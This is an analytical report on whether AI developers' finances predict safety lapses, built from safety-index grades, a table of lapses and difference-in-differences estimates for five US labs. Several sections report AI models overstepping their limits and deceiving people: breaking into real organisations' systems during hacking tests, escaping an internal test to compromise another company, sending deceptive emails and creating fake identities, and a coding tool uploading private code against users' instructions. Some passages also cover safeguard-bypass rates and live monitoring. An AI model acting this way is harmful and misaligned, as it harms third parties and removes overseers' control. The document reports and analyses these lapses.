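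Outsiders also cannot check how much the seven reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. If they differed widely about Meta, for example, a slightly different panel might have put the parent-backed group ahead.

Testing the models directly avoids much of this reliance on disclosure. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported that safeguards on models from Anthropic and OpenAI had held up, while those on models from Google and xAI had not. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the commercial testing firm Gray Swan, covers far more models. In its November 2026 results, attempts to get past safeguards against chemical weapons misuse succeeded 5.7% of the time with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI was probably short of money by then and Google was not. One model from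 each company is too little evidence to judge either company, but if tight money had already weakened OpenAI's safeguards, this test didn't detect it.

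## Whether recorded lapses are more frequent where money is tighter

Scorecards mostly grade policies, so a record of what went wrong tests the hypothesis more directly. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the five American developers had at least 21 documented safety lapses. The three independent developers averaged 4.7 and the two parent-backed ones 3.5. This fits the hypothesis, but the difference almost disappears if we sort the lapses by how much money each developer had at the time.

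### The lapses

Journalists write much more about some developers than others, so a list of everything they reported would partly measure fame. The table below covers the same three points for each company: whether it released a major model without a safety report, whether it weakened a promise to pause, and whether its systems were involved in a prominent case of harm or near-harm. Similar lawsuits against one developer count as a single lapse, as do incidents with a single cause. A row that names several developers counts as one lapse for each.

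| Date | Developer | What happened | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card | Report |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Released GPT-4.1 without a system card | Report |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Made safety requirements depend partly on competitors | Promise |
| July 2025 | xAI | Grok posted antisemitic messages on X | Harm |
| July 2025 | xAI | Released Grok 4 without a system card | Report |
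| August 2025 | Meta | Leaked rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children | Harm |
| From August 2025 | OpenAI | Families sued over deaths they blamed on ChatGPT | Harm (alleged) |
| 2025 and 2026 | Google DeepMind | Families sued Google over deaths they blamed on chatbots | Harm (alleged) |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | xAI | Grok made sexualised images of real people, including minors | Harm |
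| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause | Promise |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Reports linked Claude to a military strike on a school in Minab, Iran | Harm (alleged) |
| By April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Abandoned its promise to pause | Promise |
| April 2026 | Meta | Weakened its promise to stop development | Promise |
| January to July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Models entered outside organisations' systems during one contractor's tests | Harm |
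| July 2026 | OpenAI | Models escaped an internal test and broke into another company | Harm |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Models targeted real people and organisations during a UK government test | Harm |
| July 2026 | xAI | A coding tool uploaded users' private code without consent | Harm |

| Developer | Missing reports | Weakened promises | Harm and near-harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
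| Google DeepMind | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Google DeepMind and Meta have seven lapses between them. Three of the ten possible pairs of developers have seven or fewer, so even if money made no difference, a pair chosen at random would have a total this low 30% of the time. OpenAI also accounts for much of the gap between these two companies and the independent developers. Without OpenAI, the independent developers average 4.0 lapses, compared with 3.5 for Google DeepMind and Meta.

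### Missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and had not published a model card two weeks later. Fortune (2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to governments. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, for example, Google had agreed to be open about its safety evaluations unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Google also didn't answer when asked whether the British or American government's AI institute had tested the model, although it had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

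Google explained the delay by saying the release was experimental. It published a short model card in mid-April and a fuller report in June, so the delay was three weeks or almost three months, depending on which document counts.

OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1, saying the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). That might be reasonable, but it shows how a developer can avoid a lapse by deciding which models its promises cover.

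xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, just after the chatbot's antisemitic posts, and published a model card about six weeks later. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible" and thought it unclear whether Grok had received any safety training. Barak acknowledged working for a competitor. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but xAI had not published the results.

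If staff have already tested a model, writing up the results costs almost nothing compared with training it. A shortage of cash is therefore a poor explanation for a missing report, and it can't explain Google's at all. A missing report could also mean that the company skipped the tests, which cost much more than the write-up, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

By 2026 most complaints were about what the reports contained. California now requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, which should make missing reports rarer at both rich and poor companies. The Future of Life Institute noted OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI was the only developer to explain how its outside tests related to internal use, so it drew criticism for a practice that others may share.

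### Weakened promises to pause

Four of the five developers promised to stop developing or releasing a model if it became dangerous before they had suitable protections. All four have since loosened those promises.

| Developer | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: not to release a model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards, or keep developing one still at "critical" | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards |
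| Anthropic | September 2023: to pause training if safety measures fell behind | February 2026: will consider a pause, depending partly on competitors |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: to put development or release on hold, or add other protections, if a model reached a danger threshold too soon | April 2026: the institute's reviewers judged the promise effectively void |
| Meta | February 2025: to stop developing a model that reached "critical" risk | April 2026: reviewers found a weaker promise, undisclosed thresholds and no power for the board over releases |

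Anthropic's change attracted the most attention, probably because its promise was the best known. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not comply with its own safety procedures. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the promise covered both development and release. The replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

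Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision to narrow its safety pledge reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

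OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind had argued that some precautions do society little good unless other developers adopt them too. The institute's reviewers found similar reasoning across the industry and warned that it encourages a race to the bottom. Axios concluded in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them.

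None of these explanations mentions a shortage of money, though a company might be reluctant to admit one. The companies' finances at the time don't suggest a shortage either. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) noted that Anthropic was securing $30 billion in new funding. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division had rich parent companies, and OpenAI was raising money easily.

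A developer trying to save cash would also be unlikely to take on new work, yet Anthropic's new policy requires a published risk report every three to six months and provides for outside review. The old promise cost nothing until a model crossed a threshold, when it could have delayed that model for months. The change therefore fits a wish to avoid delay better than a shortage of cash, because a delay is expensive for a rich developer too.

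People disagree about whether openly revising a voluntary policy counts as breaking it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any developer's promises. Anthropic could reply that it announced the change and gave reasons. The table counts all four changes as lapses because the hypothesis covers weakened promises as well as broken ones.

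xAI has no lapse in this class because it had no comparable promise to weaken. The institute found no procedure in its safety framework that connects a dangerous test result to a decision about release. Counting weakened promises therefore rewards the developer that promised least. xAI also missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final safety framework, and adding that to the table would raise its total to five.

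### Harm to users and the public

A shortage of money is an especially poor explanation for Meta's chatbot rules. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta had paid legal, policy and engineering staff to review the document, and they had approved it. The company confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

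The cases at xAI also involved choices that the company could have made differently for little money. xAI blamed the antisemitic posts on an update that was live for about 16 hours. When users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. It could have imposed that block before launch, though this might have made Grok less popular. OECD's *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* (2026) describes a coding tool that sent users' private code to cloud storage, even when users had told it not to open certain files. xAI disabled the feature.

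The lawsuits are harder to interpret. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, claims that OpenAI removed safeguards from ChatGPT over time. Other families have sued Google, some over chatbots made by Character.AI, a separate start-up whose technology Google licensed and whose founders it hired in 2024. It would be reasonable to leave the Character.AI cases out of Google DeepMind's record. A lack of resources might explain some of these harms, since better protection in long, emotional conversations would take research and testing, but Google had the resources.

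Anthropic's entry is even less certain. The institute's reviewers criticised a reported link between Claude and the strike in Minab, which reportedly killed around 120 children. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know how the military had used Claude, but said the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Other developers also work with armed forces, whose operations are mostly secret, so a similar case involving one of them might never become public.

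If we count only the gravest cases, alleged or established, each of the five developers has one: the lawsuits against OpenAI and Google, Meta's rules, Grok's images and the Minab strike. By that count, neither group appears safer.

### Models that entered outside systems during tests

In 2026, models from four developers broke into real organisations' computer systems while testers were measuring their ability to hack. Many of these tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find hidden information in a practice system. Developers often switch off a model's safeguards for such tests to see what it could do without them.

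The immediate cause of most of the cases was that Irregular, a company that runs security tests for several developers, had accidentally left some of its test systems connected to the internet. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes Irregular's statement that Meta's case was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that had affected Anthropic. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed the same cause for Google's cases.

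Two parent-backed developers and two independent ones had therefore hired the same contractor and were affected by the same mistake, although a developer short of money might choose a cheaper contractor or supervise it less. Sabin also cites a source who said Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

The models' behaviour also contributed. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that its models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Disconnecting a test system from the internet costs little, but training a model to behave well when someone forgets to disconnect it takes research and computing power.

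Google said its model stopped in all three of its cases once it identified the companies as real. One of Anthropic's models also stopped, but it usually continued its attack when Anthropic reran parts of the episode, so a single good outcome may be luck.

OpenAI's most serious case, which did not involve Irregular, occurred in July, when its models got around the controls on an internal test and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were. Better communication between the teams might have helped and would have cost little.

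The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access in its own test that month. It recorded 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations, including deceptive emails and fake online identities. OpenAI (2026) noted that the institute had not told the models what they were allowed to do on the internet. The institute's monitoring detected the problem three days after the test began, and staff contained it in about an hour.

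### Matching lapses to the money available

Sorting lapses by the developer's finances when they happened is better than comparing parent-backed and independent developers. That comparison puts Anthropic in the supposedly poorer group throughout, although all its lapses in the table date from 2026, when it had plenty of money. The period from January 2025 to November 2026 covers 23 months for each of five companies, or 115 company-months.

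| Developer's finances at the time | Company-months | Lapses | Lapses per company per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 63 | 12 | 2.3 |
| Dependent on investors | 32 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Dependent or possibly constrained (xAI to May 2026) | 17 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Probably constrained (OpenAI from September 2026) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The rates are almost the same except in the last row, which covers only three months. A developer averaging 2.3 lapses a year would have none in a given three months more than half the time. Some lapses also take months to become public. Google's cases happened in May and one of Anthropic's happened in January, but they all became public in September. OpenAI may have had lapses this autumn that are not yet public.

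Changes in the technology may also hide an effect of money. In seven of the 21 lapses, models entered or targeted outside systems during tests, which the weaker models of a year or two earlier probably could not have done. All seven happened in 2026, when Anthropic had just become rich. Without them, the rates are 1.5 lapses a year for unconstrained developers, 1.1 for those dependent on investors and 2.1 for xAI before June 2026. xAI has the highest rate, as the hypothesis would predict, but that rate is based on three events at one company.

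### What counts as one lapse

The number of lapses during Irregular's tests depends on what is counted as one lapse. The main table counts one per developer because there was a single underlying fault. Anthropic counted four incidents across seven test runs, because one model attacked the same target four times. Google had three cases, and OpenAI and Meta each disclosed one.

Counting every incident separately would raise Anthropic's total from four to seven and Google DeepMind's from four to six. Anthropic, rather than OpenAI, would then have the most lapses of the five companies. The independent companies would still average more lapses than the parent-backed ones, at 5.7 compared with 4.5.

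The result of the British test depends even more on what is counted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The researchers said that all 19 came from "a few connected behaviors". Anthropic's record in this test is more than eight times worse than OpenAI's if each action is counted separately, but about the same if connected actions are counted together.

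Counting policy changes raises the same difficulty. Anthropic issued four versions of its safety policy between February and May 2026. Someone who treated every loosened sentence as a lapse would count more lapses at a company that publishes each revision than at one that rarely updates its policy.

Public incident databases don't solve the problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries. Its entries *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) appear to describe the same event, although one mentions changes to another company's systems and the other reports no damage. A researcher who simply downloaded the entries would count Meta's case twice.

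### Lapses per release and per user

Raw totals are also unfair to a developer that does more. Suppose three developers have the following records over two years. The figures are invented, but the numbers of lapses are similar to those in the main table.

| Developer | Lapses | Major releases | Users | Lapses per 10 releases | Lapses per 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large consumer company | 6 | 30 | 900 million | 2.0 | 0.7 |
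| Small consumer company | 4 | 10 | 50 million | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Business supplier | 4 | 25 | 20 million | 1.6 | 20.0 |

The large company has the most lapses in total, the small one has the most per release, and the business supplier has the most per user but the fewest per release. If the two smaller companies were short of money, the totals would count against the hypothesis, but the rates per user would strongly support it.

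Which rate to use depends on the kind of lapse. It makes sense to count missing safety reports per release, because each release is a chance to leave one out. For harmful conversations, a rate per user would be better, and a rate per hour of chatbot use better still. Neither rate helps much with weakened promises, which depend on how many promises the developer made.

It is natural to measure accidents during tests relative to the amount of testing, but even that rate can mislead when the records cover different activities. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs in which a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. Its later search covered about 481 million records of many kinds and found four, or one in 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower because most of the extra records came from activities where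 such an incident was much less likely, not because the models had become safer.

A controlled test gives a more useful rate. Anthropic tested several models in a simulation based on one of its incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. An outside body could run the same simulation on models from all five developers and compare the results without knowing how much people had used each model. The models might still behave differently outside a simulation.

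### Companies that look harder find more

Most of the incidents during tests became public because one disclosure led to another. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. That prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it encouraged other developers to do the same in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the organisations its models had broken into had noticed the break-ins before that search.

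Anthropic's record for that summer would show fewer incidents if the company had not searched for them. Its first search missed an incident, which was discovered only after Anthropic gathered more records for METR, a research organisation that is investigating independently. OpenAI's review also found further failures to contain its models, according to CTech, although a source described them as limited. The main table omits these failures because little about them is public.

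Google was slower to disclose. Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July, but Google did not confirm its three cases until 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. Google had decided that the cases did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Google said no damage was done and that the affected organisations had been told.

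At the end of August, the known incidents in Irregular's tests were three at Anthropic, one each at OpenAI and Meta, and none at Google. A few weeks later, Google's count matched the number Anthropic had first reported, although nothing about Google's safety had changed in between.

Disclosure can also drive away customers. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst quoted in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), said the incidents had eroded trust and would cause problems with customers. A developer that badly needs revenue might therefore have more reason to keep quiet, which would make poor companies look safer than they are. In this case, though, the two independent developers came forward before the two parent-backed ones, so the count probably makes the independent group look worse.

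xAI has disclosed no incident of this kind. It may have avoided the faulty tests, or it may not have searched its records. A developer that does less testing also has fewer accidents during tests, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found large gaps in xAI's.

### Lapses that were cheap to avoid

A company trying to save cash would probably drop expensive precautions before cheap ones. The table below sorts the 21 lapses by what avoiding them would have required.

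| What it would have taken | Parent-backed | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Little: a document, a setting, a stricter rule or clearer instructions | 4 | 9 |
| Staff, research or computing power | 1 | 2 |
| Accepting a delay if a promise to pause ever took effect | 2 | 2 |
| Unclear | 0 | 1 |

The lapses that would have been expensive to avoid are the two sets of lawsuits and the Hugging Face break-in. They make up one in seven lapses in both groups. If a shortage of cash were causing lapses, that share should have been larger at the independent developers. All four of xAI's lapses were cheap to avoid, though xAI was the developer most likely to have been short of money in 2025.

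Some of these judgements are debatable. A stricter rule for chatbots may cost nothing to write but make them less popular. Companies also need people to notice when a setting is wrong, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. But xAI was spending billions of dollars on data centres, so it could have afforded one.

A more serious problem is that a shortened test is much harder for outsiders to see than a missing model card. The record therefore overrepresents lapses that save little money, and developers short of money could be cutting tests without it appearing there.

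Katie Moussouris, a security specialist quoted by Osmonbekov, was surprised that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not been monitoring their models in real time. Anthropic later found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. Such monitoring is expensive because it takes computing power, but Meta could afford it and apparently did no better than the other two.

After the incidents, the independent developers described costly changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company had already suspended access to an internal model that behaved in unexpected ways, and built new tests before restoring limited access. After the Hugging Face break-in, it also delayed some training runs and devoted much more computing power to monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes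 a response that included closer monitoring and stricter requirements for contractors. Meta promised a full account of its case. Google said it had worked with Irregular on changes to the tests, but by late September it had not named the Gemini model involved. However, OpenAI had the most serious incident to respond to, and Google may have done more than it disclosed.

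## What happened when a developer's finances changed

A developer usually keeps its founders and most of its habits when its finances change, so comparing it with itself over time removes much of their influence. Each of the five developers, or its parent company, went through a large financial change in 2026, but only some of those changes came before 3 June, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest safety index.

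| Date | Change in money | Timing relative to the 3 June cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | xAI raised $20 billion | Before |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX bought xAI | Before, by four months |
| January to May 2026 | Anthropic raised over $90 billion | Before |
| March 2026 | OpenAI raised $122 billion | Before, by about two months |
| April to June 2026 | Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit | Overlapping, so too recent to judge |
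| April to June 2026 | Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative | Overlapping, so too recent to judge |
| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX listed its shares | After, by nine days |
| July to September 2026 | Meta had negative free cash flow | After |
| From September 2026 | OpenAI struggled to raise money | After |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic listed its shares | After |

### xAI joins SpaceX

Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Elon Musk's other businesses. But SpaceX paid for xAI entirely in shares, according to Asplund's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* (2026), so the purchase itself brought in no cash. It did give xAI access to SpaceX's cash, but that was running down quickly. xAI's finances clearly improved only when SpaceX went public in June.

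xAI's safety record was already poor before the purchase, with three recorded lapses in the 13 months to the end of January 2026. Devin Kim, a former engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

About a week after the purchase, Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led xAI's research and safety work, announced that he was leaving. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reported that six of the twelve founders had left. Musk said that some departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, former employees attributed the departures partly to a lack of safety standards,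 and one said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship.

xAI had one recorded lapse in the ten months from February to November 2026, when its coding tool uploaded users' private code. That is a lower rate than before, about 1.2 lapses a year instead of 2.8. But if xAI's four lapses had fallen at random across the 23 months, one or none would have landed in the last ten about 40% of the time. The one lapse also came a month after SpaceX had raised $75 billion.

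xAI's safety score moved the other way. It fell from 1.17 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to 0.65 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Governance dropped from a D to an F and information sharing from a C to a D, and these two domains account for about three-quarters of the fall. Being open and deciding who can stop a release cost little, so a shortage of cash is an unlikely reason for the decline. A less open company also reveals fewer of its lapses, which may be why xAI's lapse count improved while its score got worse.

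### Anthropic becomes rich

Anthropic is a clearer case because it went from depending on investors to having plenty of cash without changing owners. Its index score hardly changed between July 2025 and July 2026.

The total held steady, but between the last two editions Anthropic's grades rose in four domains and fell in two. Its safety framework went from a C+ to a B-, even though the company had dropped its promise to pause, because reviewers liked the policy's detail and its provision for outside reviews. The largest fall was in risk assessment, from a B to a C+. OpenAI's grade in that domain fell by the same amount after it raised $122 billion. Testing is expensive, so new money should have helped most in this domain. But the models had also become more dangerous, so the same amount of testing may have earned a lower grade.

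Anthropic's lapses increased as it got richer, from none in 2025 to four in the first eleven months of 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta, which were rich in both years, went from an average of 1.5 lapses to 2.0 (counting the lawsuits against Google in 2025). The difference-in-differences is 3.5 extra lapses at Anthropic. This is consistent with Jensen's argument about undisciplined spending, but the standard error is about 2.4, so the result could be due to chance. Two of Anthropic's four lapses were break-ins during tests, which may have had more to do with its models becoming more capable than with its new money.

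Anthropic's November listing is too recent for its effects to appear in this record. The company sold 980 million shares before trading began on 19 November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It was already rich, so the extra cash probably matters less than its new obligations to public shareholders.

### OpenAI runs into trouble raising money

OpenAI is the only developer whose finances clearly got worse in 2026. In September, as its fundraising ran into trouble, it told investors that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had said a month earlier, according to Landymore.

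OpenAI had reorganised its safety work shortly before this. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July as the company merged safety with research, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. OpenAI and the Financial Times agree that senior staff in existing teams now each handle a different risk, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the change probably saved little money.

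In August OpenAI took much more expensive precautions. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). One reason was early evidence that a model called Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the critical level.

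OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Dropping it would free about a sixth of the computing power the two use together, and customers would not notice. If Maksimovic and Titman's theory applies, a company that doubted its survival would be tempted to cut this kind of precaution. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI has done this, but three months is too short to judge.

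A shortage of money could have influenced July's reorganisation even though the reorganisation appears to have come first, because executives learn about financial trouble before outsiders do. ICT Business' *Orange Cyberdefense Establishes Cybersecurity Alliance with Mistral AI* recounts an earlier Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was trying to tighten spending while its board examined its computing deals more closely. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Sarah Friar, the finance chief, called the report's claims "ridiculous". If the report was right, the financial pressure began well before September, and some conduct that seems to predate the pressure actually followed it.

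### Alphabet and Meta spend more than they bring in

The AI laboratories may have become richer while their parents' free cash flow turned negative, so these cases may not show what happens when a rich developer becomes poorer. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative because of its capital spending, much of it for AI. Google DeepMind could have had more computing power for safety tests during the same months.

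The timing doesn't support a link with the two companies' weakened promises either. Reviewers dated both changes to April 2026 or earlier. By then, Alphabet's first negative quarter had only just begun, and the one recorded for Meta was still months away. A real test would require a parent company to cut its AI budget to save cash, which neither has done.

### DeepMind before and after Google

Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, is the oldest case and the hardest to measure. DeepMind was little more than three years old, depended on venture capital and sold no products. Nobody published system cards or safety frameworks then, so there is no record from before the sale to compare with what followed.

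DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale to Google, although Google never published its members' names. With Google's money, DeepMind built a safety research group, whose early work included ways to interrupt an AI agent without teaching it to resist interruption. DeepMind, which had no patient records before the sale, also began working with hospitals. In 2015 the Royal Free trust in London gave it the records of about 1.6 million patients, and in 2017 the UK's data regulator found that the trust had broken data protection law. Google's wealth paid for more safety research but also gave DeepMind more opportunities to cause harm.

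### Comparing two editions of the safety index

The two latest editions of the index allow a difference-in-differences comparison of all five developers. The institute collected evidence for the earlier edition up to 8 November 2025. Between that date and 3 June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all received large amounts of new money, while Google DeepMind and Meta had rich parent companies throughout. If money makes developers safer, the three independent developers should have improved relative to the other two.

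The July 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*, and the 2024 scores come from Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*.

| Developer | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
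| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Independent average | 1.40 | 1.99 | 2.05 | 1.86 | −0.19 |
| Parent-backed average | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 1.67 | +0.08 |
| Independent developers' lead | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | −0.26 |

The independent developers' lead shrank from 0.46 to 0.20, so the estimate is −0.26. Taken literally, the new money made them less safe.

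Letter grades are slightly misleading about these changes. Meta rose from a D to a D+ and xAI fell from a D to an F, both after sizeable changes in score. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C when a loss of 0.03 points took it across the 2.3 boundary. Google DeepMind lost more than twice as many points but kept its C, and Anthropic kept its C+.

The estimate could easily be due to chance. Of the ten possible pairs of developers, three improved at least as much relative to the other developers as Google DeepMind and Meta did, and all three include Meta.

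The earlier editions also give reason to doubt the assumption of parallel trends. Before the new money arrived, the independent developers' lead grew by 0.28 between the first two editions and shrank by 0.12 between the next two, so a change of 0.26 is no larger than the index's ordinary movements.

xAI and Meta, whose scores changed the most, are also the two that changed whether they answered the institute's survey. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and Meta did the opposite. Without these two companies, the estimate becomes +0.05, which is practically zero. The survey can't explain all of xAI's fall, but a company's willingness to answer may reflect a broader change in how open it wants to be.

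### What else changed between the editions

The institute changed its reviewers and its indicators. Two of the eight reviewers left and one joined. If the new panel was stricter with everyone, the subtraction removes that effect, but the panel may have been stricter mainly with weak companies. Seven of the eight companies that appeared in both editions lost points. DeepSeek, which had no connection to SpaceX, lost 0.55, slightly more than xAI.

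The two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, can't be the main reason for the result. Both are in the current harms domain, where xAI already had an F, and leaving that domain out makes the estimate more negative, about −0.45 based on letter grades.

A more serious problem is that new money takes time to change a developer's conduct. A developer has to hire and train safety staff before those staff can improve anything, and OpenAI's new funding was only about two months old at the cutoff. xAI's July 2026 score includes conduct from before SpaceX bought the company. Grok's sexualised images of real people appeared after the earlier edition's cutoff but before the purchase. The reviewers also criticised Grok 4, which first came out in July 2025.

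New laws arrived in the same months. On 28 May 2026, six days before the cutoff, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices met new requirements in California and the European Union. The institute noted that all five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The subtraction removes a law's effect only if the law affects both groups equally. Meta had more to improve than Anthropic or OpenAI, so the same law could have narrowed the gap even if no developer's finances had changed.

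Government action will also complicate comparisons for the second half of 2026, because a suspended model has fewer chances to cause harm, regardless of its developer's finances. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to suspend its new model, Fable 5, within days of its release, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

### What a stock listing changes

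Selling shares to the public brings in cash that a company doesn't have to repay, which should reduce any temptation to cut spending on safety. Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that the company planned to spend some of the money on AI computing. But a listing also changes who monitors the company and who bears the losses from its mistakes, so it could increase or reduce safety overall.

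Listed companies must publish accounts every quarter, and shareholders may sue if a company misleads them about a serious risk. This could make managers more careful. But investors have less influence over SpaceX because Musk kept control. If they dislike how he runs xAI, they can sell their shares but can't outvote him.

A listing also gives managers a share price to worry about every day. Anthropic's shares sold for $83, opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17. By early December the company's value had fallen from $1.5 trillion at listing to $1.4 trillion, according to Dina. Madsen's airline study found most accidents near the profit goal. That pattern may be more of a worry at a listed developer, because missing a revenue target would now have immediate, public consequences.

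Early owners can also sell before the consequences of a decision appear. Suppose skipping a test would gain a company $10 million this year but cost it $15 million later. An owner who must keep every share would lose $5 million, but one who can collect this year's gain and then sell half the shares to buyers who don't know the test was skipped would bear only $7.5 million of the later loss and come out $2.5 million ahead. Asplund noted that SpaceX's purchase of xAI gave xAI's investors a way to sell through the widely expected listing.

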